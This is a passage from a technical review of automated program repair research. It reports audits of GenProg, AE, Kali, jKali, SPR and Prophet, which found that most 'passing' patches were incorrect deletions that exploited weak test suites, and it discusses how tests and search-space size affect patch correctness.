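A patch could also pass without a crash if it changed PHP so that the script exited with code 0 after a failed test. The harness could not detect this. Running the script with an unmodified copy of PHP would have prevented the problem, because the patch could then have affected only the test, not the script that checked the result.

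The fault in libtiff, where 73 test scripts checked only the exit code, had a different origin. As far as the MIT group could establish, libtiff's own programmers had written those scripts to test changes made by people.

The other tools inherited both problems. Only 5 of AE's 17 libtiff patches and 7 of its 22 PHP patches were plausible, while all 15 of its patches for other programs were. Five of RSRepair's 75 libtiff patches were plausible, all for the same bug.

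With proper checks, GenProg finds passing patches for 18 of the 105 C bugs, or 17 percent. This is closer than the originally reported 52 percent to the result for Java, where PAR's developers ran a version of GenProg on 119 bugs and found passing patches for 16, or 13 percent. Qi and colleagues suggest that weak proxies explain the original difference between the C and Java results.

### The few correct patches

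GenProg produced five correct patches, three for a bug in Python and two for a bug in PHP. All five delete an `if` statement, as the developers' fixes did.

The Python case is the one with the year "70", which GenProg's developers used in 2012 to show that their tool could match a human fix. In a longer version of the audit, Qi and colleagues point out that the case did not involve a bug. The deleted code handled two-digit years correctly, and a Python programmer had removed that feature on purpose. The old version failed the negative test only because the programmers no longer wanted the feature.

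GenProg's developers had compared one other patch in detail with a human fix. That patch, for a bug that made PHP release memory too early, had needed annotations from a user. So GenProg did not repair a genuine bug unaided in either case.

The patches for the PHP bug that all three tools repaired removed an obsolete check, as did the PHP developers' own fix. AE correctly repaired one more bug, and that patch is the only correct one in the audit that is not a deletion. The bug was in PHP's function for splitting up web addresses, which could mishandle addresses that contained question marks. AE copied an existing `if` statement to a point just after an assignment that made two variables equal. There, the copied code did the same job as a block that the PHP developers had written and placed before the assignment. GenProg's designers had hoped for this kind of reuse.

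The audit also helps to explain how GenProg could in 2012 patch 11 bugs whose human fixes included changes it cannot make. Since GenProg correctly repaired only two bugs, it must have produced no correct patch for at least nine of those 11. Qi and colleagues likewise argue that GenProg's patches were much simpler than human ones because most were incorrect, and that the bugs needed complicated fixes.

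### What the wrong patches removed

GenProg had five correct patches and 105 plausible but incorrect ones, 99 of which were equivalent to a single deletion. As with nullhttpd's POST requests, the usual cause was a feature that only the negative test exercised.

The most serious cases involved safety checks. In a typical bug, a check sometimes fired when it should not have. The test suite included a case where the check fired wrongly but none where it needed to fire, so removing the check could only improve the repair tool's test results.

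One of these checks, in libtiff, guarded against integer overflow, in which a number too large for the space available wraps round to a small one. An earlier version of libtiff had lacked proper protection, and a remote attacker could exploit the hole (CVE-2006-2025) to run code on the victim's machine. The new check was faulty, and the generated patches deleted it, which reopened the hole. These patches were plausible in the strict sense, with correct output on every test, so stricter scripts would not have caught them. In fbc, the Basic compiler, a check against writing past the end of a buffer was too cautious. The patches deleted that check too, which made a buffer overflow possible.

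Other patches removed ordinary features. One left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files, and another left PHP unable to set elements of an associative array (a table that looks up values by name) to whole numbers. Two of the lighttpd patches did similar damage. GenProg's developers had concluded that the patches did little harm after replaying recorded traffic, but that experiment covered only three patches. The losses described here are far larger than any they saw, so their conclusion does not extend to the larger set.

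Some patches, like the earlier lighttpd patch, left a variable uninitialized, so they may pass the tests on one machine and fail on another.

A few deletions were easier to defend. Patches for wireshark and PHP removed memory errors by deleting the instructions that released the memory. The program then slowly uses up memory, but it may never run out, and human programmers sometimes do the same. In lighttpd, one bug made the server quit when its configuration file contained a setting it did not recognise. The patch removed the check, so the server started anyway. Qi and colleagues still classed these patches as incorrect, but accept that a program that survives an error may be more useful than one that stops.

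### GenProg's first patches, program by program

The longer version of the audit examines the patches for 11 bugs in the two 2009 papers that introduced GenProg. Qi and colleagues judged nine of the patches incorrect. The two correct ones were for motivating examples of fewer than 30 lines.

| Program | Behaviour after the patch |
|---|---|
| uniq (removes repeated lines) | Treats the user's input file as empty |
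| look (finds words in a sorted file), first bug | Takes the first option for the name of the input file and usually quits |
| look, second bug | Quits without printing any results |
| units (converts measurements) | Clears its table of units after any unit it does not recognise |
| deroff (strips typesetting commands) | Drops the rest of a line after certain delimiters |
| nullhttpd (web server) | Answers every POST request with an error |
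| indent (formats source code) | Often quits at an opening brace and loses the rest of the file |
| flex (generates text scanners) | Fails to read its input and reports false errors |
| atris (Tetris game) | Looks for the user's settings under an undefined file name |

The second patch for look shows how little some of these tests checked. The program finds a word in a file by binary search, and GenProg's patch in effect replaced the line that computes the midpoint with `exit(0)`. The test scripts checked only the exit code, but even a script that compared outputs would have accepted the patch, because the correct output for every test, positive and negative, was empty.

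The bug in the units program was a buffer that overflowed when a user typed a long line. GenProg's patch added a call that reset the table of units, after which every conversion failed. The patched program no longer failed on the input in the negative test, but the overflow remained, and a long enough input could still crash the program.

Some of the MIT group's findings differ from what GenProg's developers had written about their own patches. The developers had reported that the indent patch removed the handling of ordinary C comments. When the MIT group ran the patched program, they never saw it mishandle a C comment, but they found that it often cut files short, which is considerably worse. The developers had also suggested in 2012 that the deletions in uniq, deroff and flex might simply have removed the faulty code. The patches the MIT group examined removed part of each program's core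 functionality. The 2009 and 2012 patches may not be identical, but the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on developers' short descriptions of patches their own tool produced.

Some tests in 2009 already used weak proxies for correct output. All the tests for `uniq` and for both bugs in `look` checked only exit codes, as did the negative tests for `deroff` and `indent`. The `uniq` patch does not give the right output on its own tests.

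### A second audit, on Java programs

The audit covered only one benchmark, whose faulty scripts and old C test suites could have been the whole problem. Martinez, Xuan and colleagues tested this possibility in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, using 224 bugs from four projects in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. The four projects had 12,182 tests between them, written with JUnit, the standard Java testing framework, in which a test normally states the result it expects.

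The researchers ran three tools they had written themselves. jGenProg is a Java version of GenProg, and jKali only removes or skips code. Nopol repairs conditions, either by changing an existing `if` or by putting a new one around a statement, and it uses a logic solver to construct a condition that fits the tests. Each tool had up to three hours per attempt and stopped at its first passing patch. Together the tools found 84 patches for 47 of the bugs.

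One researcher studied each patch and then defended the verdict to a colleague in a live session. They called a patch correct if it was identical to the developer patch or had the same meaning. If they disagreed or had doubts, they marked the patch unknown. The work took more than ten full days.

| Tool | Patches | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 |
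| Total | 84 | 11 |

Of the other 73 patches, 61 were incorrect and the correctness of 12 was unknown. The share of passing patches that were correct is therefore between 13 percent, if all the unknown ones are wrong, and 27 percent, if all of them are right.

The patches were wrong for two main reasons. Many removed faulty behaviour that no other test covered, as in the C programs. Others fitted the test data too closely. For example, if the failing test used a 2 × 2 matrix, a patch might apply its fix only to 2 × 2 matrices. Such overfitting matters because a tool can produce it without deleting anything, and because Nopol, which does not search by copying and deleting statements, also produced mostly wrong patches.

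GenProg's method did somewhat better here than in the C audit. jGenProg correctly repaired five bugs, including some for which neither of the other tools found a correct patch. One of these bugs was in a function that was supposed to find where another function equals zero. It called a second version of itself without passing along the function to be solved. jGenProg added the missing argument, exactly as the developers had done. The researchers ran jGenProg only once on most bugs, and more runs might have found more patches, both correct and incorrect.

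Martinez and colleagues were also grading their own tools and had an interest in a good result, which makes their low score more convincing. The weakness of their audit is that they rated 21 of the 84 patches as hard to assess or as needing an expert. They were working on unfamiliar mathematical and charting code. The MIT group reported no such trouble with its C patches, perhaps because most were plain deletions, whose damage is easy to demonstrate.

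### Who decides that a patch is correct

Readers had reason to question whether the MIT group was impartial, because it competed with GenProg's developers. Long and Rinard had built their own repair tools, SPR and Prophet, and the audit reports that Prophet correctly repaired 14 of the 105 bugs, compared with 2 for GenProg.

The new tests are the best evidence for the audit's findings, because anyone can run them to confirm that a patch is wrong. Tests cannot confirm that a patch is right, so any mistakes in the audit are more likely to be bad patches accepted than good ones rejected. The group also thanked Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, for comments on a draft.

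The MIT group used GenProg's own benchmark, so it had not picked the bugs to make the tool look bad. The group acknowledges that the results might not carry over to other programs. It expects deletion to succeed less often where the tests cover the faulty feature more thoroughly.

### Bugs that were deliberate changes

Qi and colleagues concluded from the projects' change logs and code that 36 of the 105 bugs were deliberate changes in functionality, not errors in the original program. These changes got into the benchmark because a test for a new feature, like a test for a bug fix, fails before the change and passes afterwards.

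GenProg's record does not improve if these 36 cases are left out on the grounds that it is unfair to expect a repair tool to invent features. The Python case with two-digit years is one of the 36, so GenProg is left with at most one correct repair among the remaining 69 bugs.

GenProg's developers define a defect more broadly. *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, 2015) defines it as undesired behaviour that a programmer would like to repair. Under that definition, the handling of two-digit years became a defect when Python's programmers decided they no longer wanted it. The definition is reasonable for a benchmark, but it makes the headline number harder to interpret. "Fixing 55 out of 105 bugs" suggests that the programs were broken, and about a third of them were not. Some of the others had only trivial faults.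 Three of the wireshark bugs were debugging messages that a programmer had left switched on, and one Python bug was an error message of the wrong type.

The distinction between a fault and a change in intended behavior matters less to whether passing patches can be trusted, because a repair tool is given a failing test in either case and cannot tell which one caused it.

### What became of the test scripts

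By the time the audit appeared, GenProg's developers knew about the faulty scripts and were working on them. They had fixed the error that counted crashes as passes, but their harness still used the patched copy of PHP to run PHP's test script, and the libtiff scripts still checked only exit codes.

Later in 2015, Le Goues and colleagues released an expanded ManyBugs, with 185 bugs instead of the original 105, and reported that they had checked all the bugs more rigorously. On GenProg's *Experiments* page, the developers now mark the 2012 set as deprecated and refer readers to the 2015 release for "important corrections".

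The corrections did not solve the libtiff problem. On the benchmark's website, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, its developers concede that libtiff's test suite is "particularly weak" for strong claims about correctness. They say they relied on each project's own tests because they did not know enough to work out what its programmers intended. They thank Qi and colleagues for studying the issue and point to the stricter scripts the MIT group wrote. In 2017 they published a note of clarifications, with results from other test scripts.

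Both sides therefore agree that the scripts were inadequate. The number of ManyBugs bugs that a tool "repairs" depends on which set of scripts its developers used, so two published figures may not be comparable. With better scripts alone, GenProg's results would still have been poor. When the MIT group reran GenProg with corrected scripts and tests that exposed the earlier bad patches, it eventually found no patches.

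### Whether matching the developers is too strict

In 2025, Le Goues and colleagues called the now customary comparison with the developer patch "likely overly restrictive", because even experienced programmers fix the same bug in different ways. They gave the example of the openldap patch, whose limit of 127 tags makes no difference in practice.

The objection has some merit, and it applies more to the Java audit than to the MIT one. Martinez and colleagues defined a correct patch as one with the same meaning as the developer's, though it did not have to match line by line. A patch that fixed the bug in another acceptable way might therefore not have counted as correct. The MIT group used the developer patch to confirm verdicts it had reached on other grounds.

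A version of the problem still affects any judge who looks for an input that exposes a difference. The openldap patch and the developers' version would probably behave differently on a request with tag number 200, so a strict judge could call the patch incorrect, even though no real client sends such a request. A fair test should use inputs that people might plausibly need the program to handle, or that an attacker might send.

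The patches in the MIT audit mostly fail by this more lenient standard too, because people need gzip to decompress ordinary files and attackers send malicious images. A more forgiving judge might accept a few borderline patches, such as the one that lets lighttpd start with an unknown setting. But only 18 of the 105 bugs had a patch that passed the bug's own tests, so accepting all of those patches would still leave the number of fixed bugs 37 below what GenProg's developers had reported.

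Le Goues and colleagues add that the right standard depends on how a patch will be used. People may reasonably expect less from a suggestion that a programmer will read and revise than from a patch that is deployed automatically. This is a good argument for more than one standard, but it supports the strict one for the use GenProg's developers had proposed in 2012, in which a server would patch itself with no programmer present.

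## Repair tools that only delete code

Most of the passing patches Qi and colleagues examined amounted to a single deletion, so they built Kali, a tool that can only remove behaviour. Kali serves as a control because it cannot add a missing check or handle a forgotten case. If it finds passing patches for as many bugs as GenProg does, then finding passing patches is not evidence that a tool can repair programs.

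### How Kali searches

Kali makes three kinds of edit:

- It forces a branch by making the condition of an `if` statement always true or always false.
- It inserts a `return` before a statement, so that the rest of the function never runs. If the function returns a whole number, Kali tries both 0 and -1. If it returns a pointer, Kali tries a null pointer.
- It removes a statement, along with any statements inside it.

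To decide where to edit, Kali records which statements each test runs and when each statement last runs. According to the longer version of the audit by Qi and colleagues, it ranks statements higher when more negative tests run them. It breaks ties in favour of statements that fewer positive tests run, and then in favour of those that run later in the negative tests. It keeps the top 500 statements across all files.

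Kali can generate at most five patches for each statement: two that force a branch, two that insert a return and one that removes the statement. Its search space was always under 1,700 patches, and ranged from 737 to 1,699 for the bugs it patched. The earlier tools appear to have search spaces of tens of thousands of patches, even though their users must first specify the source file to repair.

Kali's search is deterministic. It tries all the forced branches, then the inserted returns, then the removals, each group in order of rank. For each candidate, it runs the negative tests first, rejects the candidate at the first wrong output, and accepts it if it passes every test. It typically found a patch in tens of minutes. When it found none, searching the whole space always took less than seven hours.

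The `mean` function again serves as an example, with the empty list as the negative test and [7] as the positive one. The function has no `if` condition to force true or false, and no inserted `return` passes both tests. Kali then tries removing lines, starting with the last one to run. Removing line 9 leaves the division by zero in place, so the function still crashes. With line 8 removed, the function passes both tests, and Kali accepts the patch. The correct patch adds a check, which is outside Kali's search space. With [4, 6] as a second positive test, Kali would find no patch.

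### Kali against GenProg and AE

Qi and colleagues ran Kali on the same 105 bugs as GenProg and AE.

| | GenProg | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 27 | 27 |
| Bugs correctly repaired | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Kali found a plausible patch for every one of GenProg's 18 bugs and for 24 of AE's 27.

The comparison was not perfectly even, because Kali ran with corrected test scripts, whereas GenProg had used the faulty ones and might have stopped at a bogus patch before reaching a plausible one. This doesn't seem to have lowered GenProg's total much. When the MIT group reran GenProg with corrected scripts, it found no passing patch for any of the 37 bugs that had dropped out of its total. The corrected libtiff scripts still did not check the images completely, so the researchers inspected the output themselves and excluded seven more of Kali's patches from its total.

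Kali is less of a pure placebo for two other reasons. Its developers designed it after seeing which patches passed on this benchmark, so its success there was not very surprising. It can also force a branch, which can make code run in situations where it did not run before. GenProg cannot do this directly because it never edits a condition.

Even so, the result weakens any claim based on the number of bugs patched. Requiring patches to pass the tests rules out most candidates, but only one in nine of the bugs Kali patched got a correct patch, the same proportion as for GenProg and AE. GenProg and AE can also insert and copy code, yet neither produced plausible patches for more bugs on this benchmark than Kali did by deletion alone. Qi and colleagues did not recommend using Kali to repair programs.

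### When deletion is the right fix

Two of Kali's three correct patches are for the bugs that GenProg, RSRepair and AE also repaired: Python's withdrawn support for two-digit years and PHP's obsolete check. The PHP check, in a function that compares parts of two strings, ended the comparison early. Kali disabled it by adding "and false" to its condition.

The third patch is more interesting because neither GenProg nor AE found any patch for the bug. A piece of PHP code joined two strings, but if the first was empty it returned nothing and so lost the second. Kali forced the joining branch to run every time. Joining an empty string to the second string gives the second string, which is the right answer. The PHP developers rewrote the other branch to copy the second string, with the same effect. (In its prose, the audit lists PHP's web-address bug, which AE repaired, among Kali's successes,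 but the results table shows that Kali found no patch for it.)

Deletion can be correct when the code no longer has a purpose, or when the remaining code already handles the special case. But test results may look much the same when the deletion is wrong, as with libtiff's overflow check, which the program still needed.

### Deletion patches in everyday Java development

Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, studied why patches that only delete code pass the tests. They used failed builds from open-source Java projects, collected between February 2017 and September 2018 from a service that rebuilds and tests a project after each change. They picked 4,105 builds in which exactly one test had failed and reran them. Of these, 1,918 builds from 674 projects still failed in that way. In 949 the program gave a result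 that the test rejected, and in 969 it crashed with an exception.

Ginelli and colleagues chose jKali, the Java version of Kali that Martinez and colleagues had already run on Defects4J, over Arja-Kali. Arja-Kali had more reported patches for Defects4J bugs, 72 against jKali's 27, but when they applied those 72 patches, only 23 worked. Another 46 made the failing test pass but broke others, apparently because Arja-Kali had run only part of the test suite. GenProg's total had shrunk for a similar reason.

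jKali found 129 patches for 52 of the 1,918 builds, or 2.7 percent. It produced a correct patch for only two. The researchers sorted the 52 builds by the reason that the patches passed:

| Reason | Wrong result | Crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak test suite | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Flaky test | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Buggy test | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Rottening test | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 24 | 52 |

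The familiar problem is a weak test suite. In one project, a test checked the status code of a web request but not its headers, and jKali removed the line that set the headers.

A flaky test passes or fails unpredictably, whatever the patch does. For one build with a flaky test, jKali produced a patch that forced a condition to be true and another that forced the same condition to be false, and both passed. Running the failing test several times before starting a repair would catch many of these cases.

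A buggy test checks for the wrong behaviour. In one project, programmers had changed the program to trim a command's output but had not updated the test, and jKali's patch undid the trimming.

A rottening test contains a check that runs only under some condition. One such test compared a to-do item's priority with the expected value, but only if the saved item had a priority. jKali stopped the program from saving the priority, so the check never ran.

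In half of the 52 builds, the patch passed because the failing test was flaky, mistaken or able to skip its own check. The programmers' own fixes are consistent with this. Ginelli and colleagues could identify the fix for 33 builds, and in 19 of them the programmers had changed the test or its data rather than the program. The researchers conclude that a passing deletion is a good signal of a problem in the tests. This is plausible, but they did not check how programmers fixed the builds for which jKali found no patch, so it is unclear whether test fixes are unusually common among the 52.

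Programmers fixed six of the builds by removing code or undoing a change, and jKali found a correct patch for only two of those six. In one of the other four, the programmers removed an annotation that affected a record's ID, while jKali removed the line that stored the ID. In one of the two builds that jKali fixed correctly, the program had crashed when it saved data. jKali found a patch that removed the same assignment as the programmers had, but it also found an incorrect patch that passed by removing the instruction that saved the data to the database.

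The type of crash also affected how often deletion worked. jKali patched 9 of the 124 builds that crashed because the program used an object that did not exist, since deleting the code that uses the object prevents the crash. It patched only 1 of the 241 that crashed because the program called a function at the wrong time. Deleting that call is usually not enough, because the program needs a different call in its place.

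### Wrong deletions as clues to the fault

A programmer may still learn something from an incorrect deletion. It shows that the failure depends on the deleted code, whereas an ordinary ranking of suspicious statements shows only that the code ran when the test failed. Qi and colleagues compared each of Kali's 24 incorrect patches with the developer patch:

| Where Kali's patch was | Bugs |
|---|---|
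| On a line that the developers also changed | 13 |
| In the same function, 10 to 119 lines away | 5 |
| In another function, linked by a call or shared data | 5 |
| No useful connection | 1 |

In some cases Kali deleted code that the developers fixed by wrapping it in an `if` statement. The deletion showed which code ran too often, but the developers had to work out when it should run. Three of the 13 closest matches are less impressive because they are for the wireshark "bugs" with stray debugging messages.

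Kali's patches are also easier to read than GenProg's. GenProg may combine several changes that have the same effect as one deletion. It also works on code the compiler has already expanded, while Kali edits the original source.

Ginelli and colleagues reported less encouraging results on location. In 14 of their builds the programmers had fixed the program itself, and in 8 of these jKali's patches were in an entirely different place. They advise programmers to treat a deletion as a hint about the cause of a failure, not as a guide to which line to change. The two sets of results differ less than they appear to. If Kali's three correct patches are included, 16 of its 27 patches closely matched the developers' location, compared with 6 of 14 for jKali, and both samples are small. Both groups judged usefulness by comparing patches with the eventual fix, which does not show whether the patches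 would have helped a programmer find that fix faster.

Later researchers also used candidate patches that fail. *Can Automated Program Repair Refine Fault Localization?* (2019) describes ProFL, which uses the test results of a repair tool's candidate patches to improve a ranking of suspicious code. This can help even with bugs the tool can't repair, and the researchers report that ProFL improved on the best existing fault localization methods.

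### Whether better tests leave less room for deletion

The Kali experiment used old C programs with weak test suites, so its results may not generalize. Qi and colleagues expected deletion to work less often with better test suites, and the share of bugs that deletion can patch falls sharply outside their benchmark.

| Bugs | Tool | Patched | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 C bugs | Kali | 27 (26%) | 3 |
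| 224 Defects4J bugs | jKali | 22 (10%) | 1 |
| 1,918 failed Java builds | jKali | 52 (3%) | 2 |

Ginelli and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to how researchers built the earlier benchmarks, which were small and selective. They cite another large experiment, in which jKali patched 52 of 2,141 Java bugs, or 2.4 percent. None of these studies measured how well the tests covered each bug, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from better testing.

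The objection is therefore probably right about how often deletions pass, but the few that passed on the Java programs were no more likely to be correct than those on the C programs. A low pass rate for deletion also means little unless it is compared with the rate for the tool being checked. On Defects4J, jGenProg patched only five more bugs than jKali, but it repaired five correctly to jKali's one. GenProg's method did therefore achieve more than deletion there, though the counts of passing patches barely show it.

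High coverage also doesn't guarantee that a test suite will catch a bad deletion, because a test can run a line without checking what the line does. In one Defects4J bug, a function that returned an array of random samples sometimes threw an exception while filling the array. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* describes how jKali removed the line that put the samples into the array. This stopped the exception, but the function then returned an array of empty entries. The test passed because it checked only that the array had length 1.

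Gaps of this kind are common even in well-tested software. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, analysed more than 28,000 methods (the functions of a Java program) in 21 projects. They removed the body of each method that the tests ran, substituting fixed return values such as 0 and 1 where the method had to return something. This change is much like Kali's inserted `return`. When they reran the tests, they found that every project had some methods whose bodies could be removed without any test failing.

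Programmers may have good reasons to leave such gaps. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 of these methods with the developers of three projects, the developers thought only 30 were worth more testing. But if the rest are left as they are, a repair tool can delete their code without failing a test.

Martinez and colleagues used this weakness to find bugs with inadequate tests. Of the 22 bugs that jKali patched, they left out the one it repaired correctly and listed the other 21 as "under-specified", meaning that the tests check too little of the correct behaviour. They advise checking any claimed repair of those 21 bugs by hand. For three of them, they could not tell whether jKali's deletion was wrong, so the list may be slightly too long. A patch for a listed bug can still be correct. Nopol repaired one of the 21 correctly, although jKali's incorrect deletion for the same bug also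 passed the tests.

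## How many passing patches are correct, and what stronger tests change

A tool that stops at its first passing patch in effect draws one patch from all those in its search space that pass. If each of them is equally likely to come first, then:

chance of a correct result = number of correct patches ÷ number of passing patches

The passing patches include the correct ones. Some made-up numbers show how the chance can change:

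| Illustrative case | Correct | Passing | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| A new test rejects 30 wrong patches | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Original tests, larger search space | 3 | 120 | 2.5% |
| No correct patch in the space | 0 | 40 | 0% |

Better tests reduce the number of passing patches, which helps only if some of them are correct. A larger search space can add correct patches and still lower the chance that a passing patch is correct, if the number of wrong passing patches grows faster. For GenProg, the share of passing patches that are correct often overestimates the chance of finding a correct one first, because GenProg is much more likely to try a deletion than any particular insertion.

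### SPR's larger search space

Applying the formula to real bugs requires listing a tool's patches and counting the correct ones. Long and Rinard, of the MIT group, did this for SPR and Prophet, which share a search space.

Long and Rinard describe SPR in *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis*, and unlike GenProg, it can edit conditions. It can add a clause to an existing `if`, put a new `if` around a statement, or insert a conditional `return`, `break` or jump. It can also initialise memory, replace one variable, function or constant with another, and copy a statement with one value changed.

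Testing every possible condition would take too long, so SPR works in stages. In `mean`, it could put a placeholder condition around line 8, the division, and run the negative test with the placeholder set to true and then to false. With false, the division doesn't run and the function returns 0, as the test expects. SPR then looks for a real condition that is false in that run and true in the positive tests. The result could be this correct patch:

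```c
if (n != 0) sum = sum / n;
```

If no setting of the placeholder makes the program pass the negative test, SPR skips every patch of that form at once. In the repairs that Long and Rinard analysed, this ruled out more than 99 percent of the placeholders before SPR tried to write a condition.

SPR can still delete code by giving a statement a condition that is never true. *Angelix*, a paper by Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury on a competing tool, reports that many of SPR's plausible patches delete functionality.

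### Counting correct and passing patches

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) removed the 36 deliberate changes from GenProg's benchmark, leaving 69 bugs. They built 16 versions of the search space. Each covered the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements, with or without each of two extensions. One extension allowed more kinds of condition, such as `<` and `>` comparisons. The other allowed SPR and Prophet to replace a value with a small expression, such as the sum of two variables.

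The researchers generated all 1,104 search spaces (16 for each bug) and checked whether each contained a correct patch. For 24 of the bugs, at least one search space did. They then ran both tools on every search space for those 24 bugs. Each run continued past the first passing patch for up to 12 hours and recorded every passing patch it found. The researchers judged by hand which ones were correct.

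Correct patches were rare. For 45 of the 69 bugs, no version of the space contained any, and no bug had more than four. In the standard version, with 200 statements and no extensions, Prophet found 2,849 passing patches for the 24 bugs, of which 25 were correct. The proportion varied enormously from bug to bug:

| Bug | Passing | Correct | Chance by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| libtiff, first bug | 1,703 | 1 | 0.06% |
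| libtiff, second bug | 328 | 1 | 0.3% |
| PHP, hardest case | 92 | 1 | 1% |
| fbc | 47 | 2 | 4% |
| gzip | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| PHP, obsolete check | 26 | 4 | 15% |
| gmp, one of two bugs | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Five other PHP bugs | 1 each | 1 each | 100% |

Long and Rinard conclude that, outside PHP, passing patches typically outnumber correct ones by at least hundreds to one. That is true of the totals, but 89 percent of the passing patches outside PHP were for three bugs in libtiff, whose tests are known to be weak. Of the two gmp bugs, one had three passing patches, two of them correct, and the other had 111, none of them correct.

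In PHP, 18 of 285 passing patches were correct (6 percent), compared with 7 of 2,564 in the other programs (0.3 percent). The researchers attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has over ten times as many tests as any other in the benchmark. This is the study's best evidence that stronger tests make a passing patch more likely to be correct, though PHP differs from the other programs in more than its tests. Even so, 69 patches for one bug and 92 for another passed PHP's 8,471 tests, and only one patch for each bug was correct.

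### What happened when the search space grew

Extending the search space added correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet repaired fewer bugs. The table counts only bugs with a correct patch in the search space.

| Search space | Bugs with a correct patch | Correct patch came first | Wrong patch came first | Nothing passed in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| More kinds of condition | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
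| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 statements, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

SPR's number of correct first patches also fell, from 11 in the standard search space to 7 in the largest. Neither tool produced more of them in any larger space than in the standard one.

The second row shows the effect of extra wrong patches most clearly. Allowing more kinds of condition made no additional bugs fixable, but it raised the number of passing patches that Prophet found from 2,849 to 11,415. The number of correct patches it found fell from 25 to 19, because it spent much of its 12 hours on the additional wrong ones. A wrong patch that passes takes longer to test than one that fails, because the tool must run the entire test suite on a passing patch but can drop a failing one at the first failed test.

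Faster computers would help with the time-outs in the last column but not with the 11 bugs for which a wrong patch came first, because a tool that stops at its first passing patch would still return the wrong one.

These results come from one benchmark and one family of search spaces, and Long and Rinard judged patches from their own tools. They report that every correct patch matched the developers' fix and that no patch was hard to classify.

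### GenProg with stronger tests

Qi and colleagues tested whether better tests would make GenProg produce correct patches. They repaired the PHP harness, made the libtiff scripts compare images, or information about them, with the correct output, and fixed a gmp script that had checked only part of the output. For each plausible but wrong GenProg patch, they added a test that exposed it. They then used the same random seed to repeat each GenProg run that had produced a wrong patch.

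GenProg found 13 new patches for two bugs, one in libtiff and one in lighttpd. All 13 were wrong. The researchers added two more tests to expose them and ran GenProg again, and it found no patches.

Long and Rinard report that at most two extra tests per bug blocked every GenProg patch except the five correct ones. However, the researchers wrote those tests after seeing the wrong patches, which let them target specific errors. A programmer adding tests beforehand would have to guess what GenProg might break. A longer search, or one with different random seeds, might also have found more wrong patches that passed the extra tests.

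Qi and colleagues summarise the result as "Stronger Test Suites Don't Help", which is true only of the number of correct patches. The stronger tests stopped GenProg from returning wrong patches, but it had no correct ones to return instead. Even so, returning no patch is usually better than returning one that reopens a security hole.

### Two explanations for the missing repairs

Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons why GenProg found nothing. The first is that GenProg's search space may lack correct patches for these bugs. SPR's standard space contains correct patches for 20 of the original 105 bugs (the 19 above and Python's withdrawn support for two-digit years). GenProg could have generated only 3 of those 20 patches.

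The three patches in GenProg's space are for the two bugs that GenProg repaired and the PHP web-address bug that AE repaired. So GenProg missed only one correct patch known to be in its space, the one for the PHP bug. For the other 17 of the 20 bugs, SPR's patch is outside that space, so no method of searching it could have found that patch. The space may still contain different correct fixes for those bugs that SPR cannot make, but no one has listed the whole space to check.

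The second explanation is that GenProg's fitness score gives the search little guidance, because most bugs in the benchmark have only one negative test. Suppose a bug has 100 positive tests, each with weight 1, and one negative test with weight 10, and a correct fix needs two separate edits. The faulty program scores 100 and the full fix scores 110. A variant with only one of the two edits still fails the negative test, so it scores 100 at best, the same as a variant with a useless edit. The score therefore doesn't favor keeping the useful edit. Giving the negative test more weight raises the score of a complete fix but not of a partial one.

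As evidence, Qi and colleagues cite RSRepair, whose random search usually needed fewer candidates than GenProg. The comparison covered only bugs for which GenProg had already reported patches. Most of the plausible patches for those bugs were equivalent to a single deletion, which a random search can find easily, so the comparison provides little evidence about fixes that need several edits.

Long and Rinard found that 34 of the 69 real bugs needed changes to at least three statements, even after allowing for several extensions to SPR. Unlike SPR, GenProg can combine edits, but without credit for partial progress it would have to find the right combination largely by chance.

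For the bugs whose correct patches are known, GenProg's limited search space explains far more of its failures than its search method does. But experiments with SPR and Prophet show that a larger space alone would not have been enough, because it also contains many more wrong patches that pass the tests. The order in which a tool tries patches therefore becomes important.

### How Prophet ranks patches

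Prophet searches the same space of patches as SPR and uses the same tests, but tries the patches in a different order. SPR follows handwritten rules, such as trying changes to existing conditions first. Prophet learns its order from fixes that programmers have made, as Long and Rinard describe in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*.

They collected 777 successful fixes from eight open-source projects. When they tested Prophet on a program that was also in this collection, they left out that program's own fixes, so Prophet could not simply have learned the answers. Apart from a scaling factor, it scores each patch as follows:

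score = (1 − β)^r × e^(θ·φ)

*r* is the statement's place in the list of suspicious statements, and β sets how quickly the score falls as *r* increases. The features φ are yes-or-no facts about the patch and the code around it, and θ contains a learned weight for each. Training adjusts the weights so that the programmers' own fixes score high compared with other possible patches.

Some of the learned weights are intuitive. A patch scores higher if it checks a pointer that nearby code is about to use, since programmers often forget such checks. It scores lower if it changes a variable that nearby code also changes.

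In one PHP bug, `isset()`, which checks whether a value exists, could trigger an error message when given a position beyond the end of a string. The correct patch puts a condition around the line that reports the error. Another patch returns from the function just before that line. It also passes, because the negative test doesn't check a result that the function should have set before returning. Prophet ranks this patch lower because the return comes before an assignment in the same block, a pattern its trained model penalises heavily.

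The researchers compared several orders on the 19 bugs with a correct patch in the standard space:

| Order of trying patches | Correct patch came first | Correct patch found within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
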